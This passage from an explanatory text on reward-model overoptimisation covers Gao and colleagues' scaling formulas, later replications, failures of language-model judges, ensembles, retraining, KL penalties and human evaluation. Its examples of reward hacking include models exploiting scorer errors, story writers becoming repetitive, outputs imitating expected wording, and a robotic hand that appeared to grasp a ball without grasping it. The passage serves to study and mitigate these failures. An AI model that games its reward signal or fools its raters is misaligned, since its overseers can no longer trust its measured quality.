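Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. With 60,000 outputs, the gain would fall to 1.16. The small scorer's rating keeps rising after the peak, so a developer who looks only at that rating can't tell that quality is falling.

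Larger scorers had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and at a higher level. In the example, halving β would double the maximum gain and move the peak to far more outputs than a developer could draw. More training data for the scorer also helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model raised the starting quality and left less to gain, but didn't noticeably increase overoptimisation.

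Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using only results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain why the gold score fell, since they would only slow its rise. The researchers mainly blame the distribution shift that optimisation causes. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep giving longer answers higher scores far beyond the point where length helps.

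The experiment may still understate the problem, because the gold scorer was itself a reward model, larger than the others but built like them. If the large and small models share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores even though people would see no improvement.

### Later tests

Several later studies found similar curves with other methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold scorer. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall more than the exact formula. *RePO* (2025) also got a good fit with a different measure of how far training had gone.

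Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-scorer design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to:

√( min( log M, KL ) )

Moving further from the original model helps only until the KL divergence reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. Beyond that point, the scorer's training data can't support any more improvement. The measured gain closely fitted the predicted √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest scorers. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by less than 3%. The experiments selected or reweighted stored outputs and did not train a new model,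 so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

Language-model judges can fail in the same way when developers use them for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had judges choose the better of two stories and trained story-writing models on the judges' choices. A larger model, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold scorer. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

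The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight settings the gold scorer gave lower ratings to the writers trained with them. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's Elo rating, which summarises how often its stories win comparisons, rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer trained with the original, untuned judge at the same point in training. On the usual Elo scale, the fall from 803 to 501 means the gold scorer would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set therefore isn't enough to tell whether it will remain reliable when a model trains against it. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the lower ratings.

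Even the successful writers were obviously repetitive. In one setting with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the best-rated writer's stories began with the same line. The gold scorer compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across the whole set.

A scorer can mislead even when developers change only a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Wahi in which one prompt change raised a model's score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's explanations matched the expected ones. The model had begun to imitate the expected wording, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

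Optimising against an imperfect scorer does not always make outputs worse. A scorer that rates every output exactly one point too high, for example, still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise treats the gap between score and quality as something to measure in each case.

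### A second scorer

Developers can train against one scorer and report the result of another. In the best-of-100 example, a second scorer whose errors are independent of the first's would give the chosen output an average score of 1.77, which equals its true average quality. If the two scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer would give it an average of 2.66, overstating its quality by half as much as the first scorer does.

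Two scorers trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes. If raters often labelled harmless mentions of gay people as toxic, every classifier trained on those labels may do the same, whatever its design. Welbl and colleagues used a classifier to reject drafts, and Korbak and colleagues used the Detoxify classifier. Both classifiers were trained on comment data that the two papers credit to Borkan and colleagues (2019). If a model were optimised against one of these classifiers, testing it with the other would help catch errors specific to the first network, but not errors that come from the shared labels. Scorers built on the same language model can also share errors from its original training.

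Both problems affect the comparison by Raychev and colleagues. Their gold scorer gave only verdicts, came from the same model family as the judges and supplied the judges' training labels, so it may have favoured writers trained by the verdict-only judges. As a check, the researchers had another model from the same family compare 80 pairs of stories. It chose the story from the verdict-only side in 42 of them (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%), which neither confirms nor rules out the gold scorer's preference.

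An ensemble combines several scorers during training, for example by averaging their scores. Averaging four scorers with independent errors would raise the quality of the best of 100 outputs from 1.77 to 2.24. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the quality would be 1.97, and adding more scorers could not raise it above 2.05. Experiments also suggest that ensembles help only partly. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles can reduce overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the phrase "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble used for training also can't serve as an independent check, because the model has been optimised against all of its members.

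### Retraining the scorer and limiting optimisation

If overoptimisation comes from distribution shift, developers can collect new labels on the model's current outputs and retrain the scorer. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new scorer for each, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of the number of rounds would therefore add the same amount. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate's assumption that α and β stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports evidence that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less with each round. New labels also can't remove the ordinary random errors that α reflects.

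A simpler remedy is to optimise less, either by stopping early or by adding a penalty on the KL divergence, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The scorer gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two good outputs correctly but scores the worst one highest. Suppose the original model produces the worst output 1% of the time and each of the others 49.5% of the time. The table shows the optimal model for different penalties.

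| Weight of the KL penalty | Share of the worst output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 52% | 0.64 |

Some optimisation helps here because it mostly shifts the model from the second output to the first. It is hard to tell when to stop, because the scorer's average keeps rising.

The evidence on KL penalties is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did, and didn't improve it at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of a similar restraint, the weakest setting did best, with the writer's gold rating peaking at over 1,100, compared with less than 400 at the strongest. Those runs had probably not reached the point at which more optimisation hurts.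 A limit that suits one scorer may therefore be far too tight for another, and a developer needs some independent measure of quality to set it.

### Choosing a model by its evaluation score

An evaluation scorer can influence a model even if developers never use it for training, because they may use its results to choose which version to keep. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model during training, tests each on 1,000 outputs, and chooses the one with the lowest measured violation rate. If every version has a true violation rate of 1%, the lowest measured rate will be a little under 0.5% on average. Reporting that rate would make the chosen version look about twice as safe as the others, although the difference is due to chance.

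Testing the chosen version on new outputs fixes this part of the problem, because luck doesn't carry over. But if some versions really produce more violations that the scorer misses, selection favours those versions, and the same scorer will miss the same kinds of violation in the new outputs. The best-of-100 calculation applies here too, with versions of the model in place of outputs. Reporting the chosen version's violation rate therefore requires a different scorer from the one used to choose it, or human labels.

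Korbak and colleagues chose some of their training settings partly by the same scores they later reported. They also considered how closely each model's outputs matched GPT-3's, which would have counted against settings that scored well by producing degenerate text. They tried a limited number of settings, so this selection probably had a much smaller effect than the training itself.

Raychev and colleagues' small check with a second judge has a related weakness. The stories came from the versions of each writer that the gold scorer had rated highest, which would have favoured any versions that the gold scorer overrated. Their work also shows that choosing a scorer by its test accuracy can backfire. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold scorer on 79.2% of the fixed test pairs partway through its training and on 82.3% later, but the earlier version trained the better writer.

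### Human labels after optimisation

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends judging the final system with human verdicts that were not used to train it. The study by Welbl and colleagues is good evidence for this, because its human ratings confirmed that toxicity had fallen and showed how many of the remaining flags were false.

As with any reused scorer, some of the labels should go to unflagged outputs from the new model. In the example at the start of this section, 3,000 unflagged outputs would contain about six violations. With the same share of outputs flagged, they would contain only about 0.3 if the scorer had kept its original sensitivity of 90%. A few thousand labels would probably reveal the drop in sensitivity, if the raters can recognise the violations.

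Raters can't always do that, especially if human approval was the training signal. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. A second group of raters watching from the same camera angle would have made the same mistake, so the check would need another angle or a sensor in the hand. Developers can also make a human check less reliable by adjusting the model until a sample passes, so the result they report should come from new outputs and preferably new raters.
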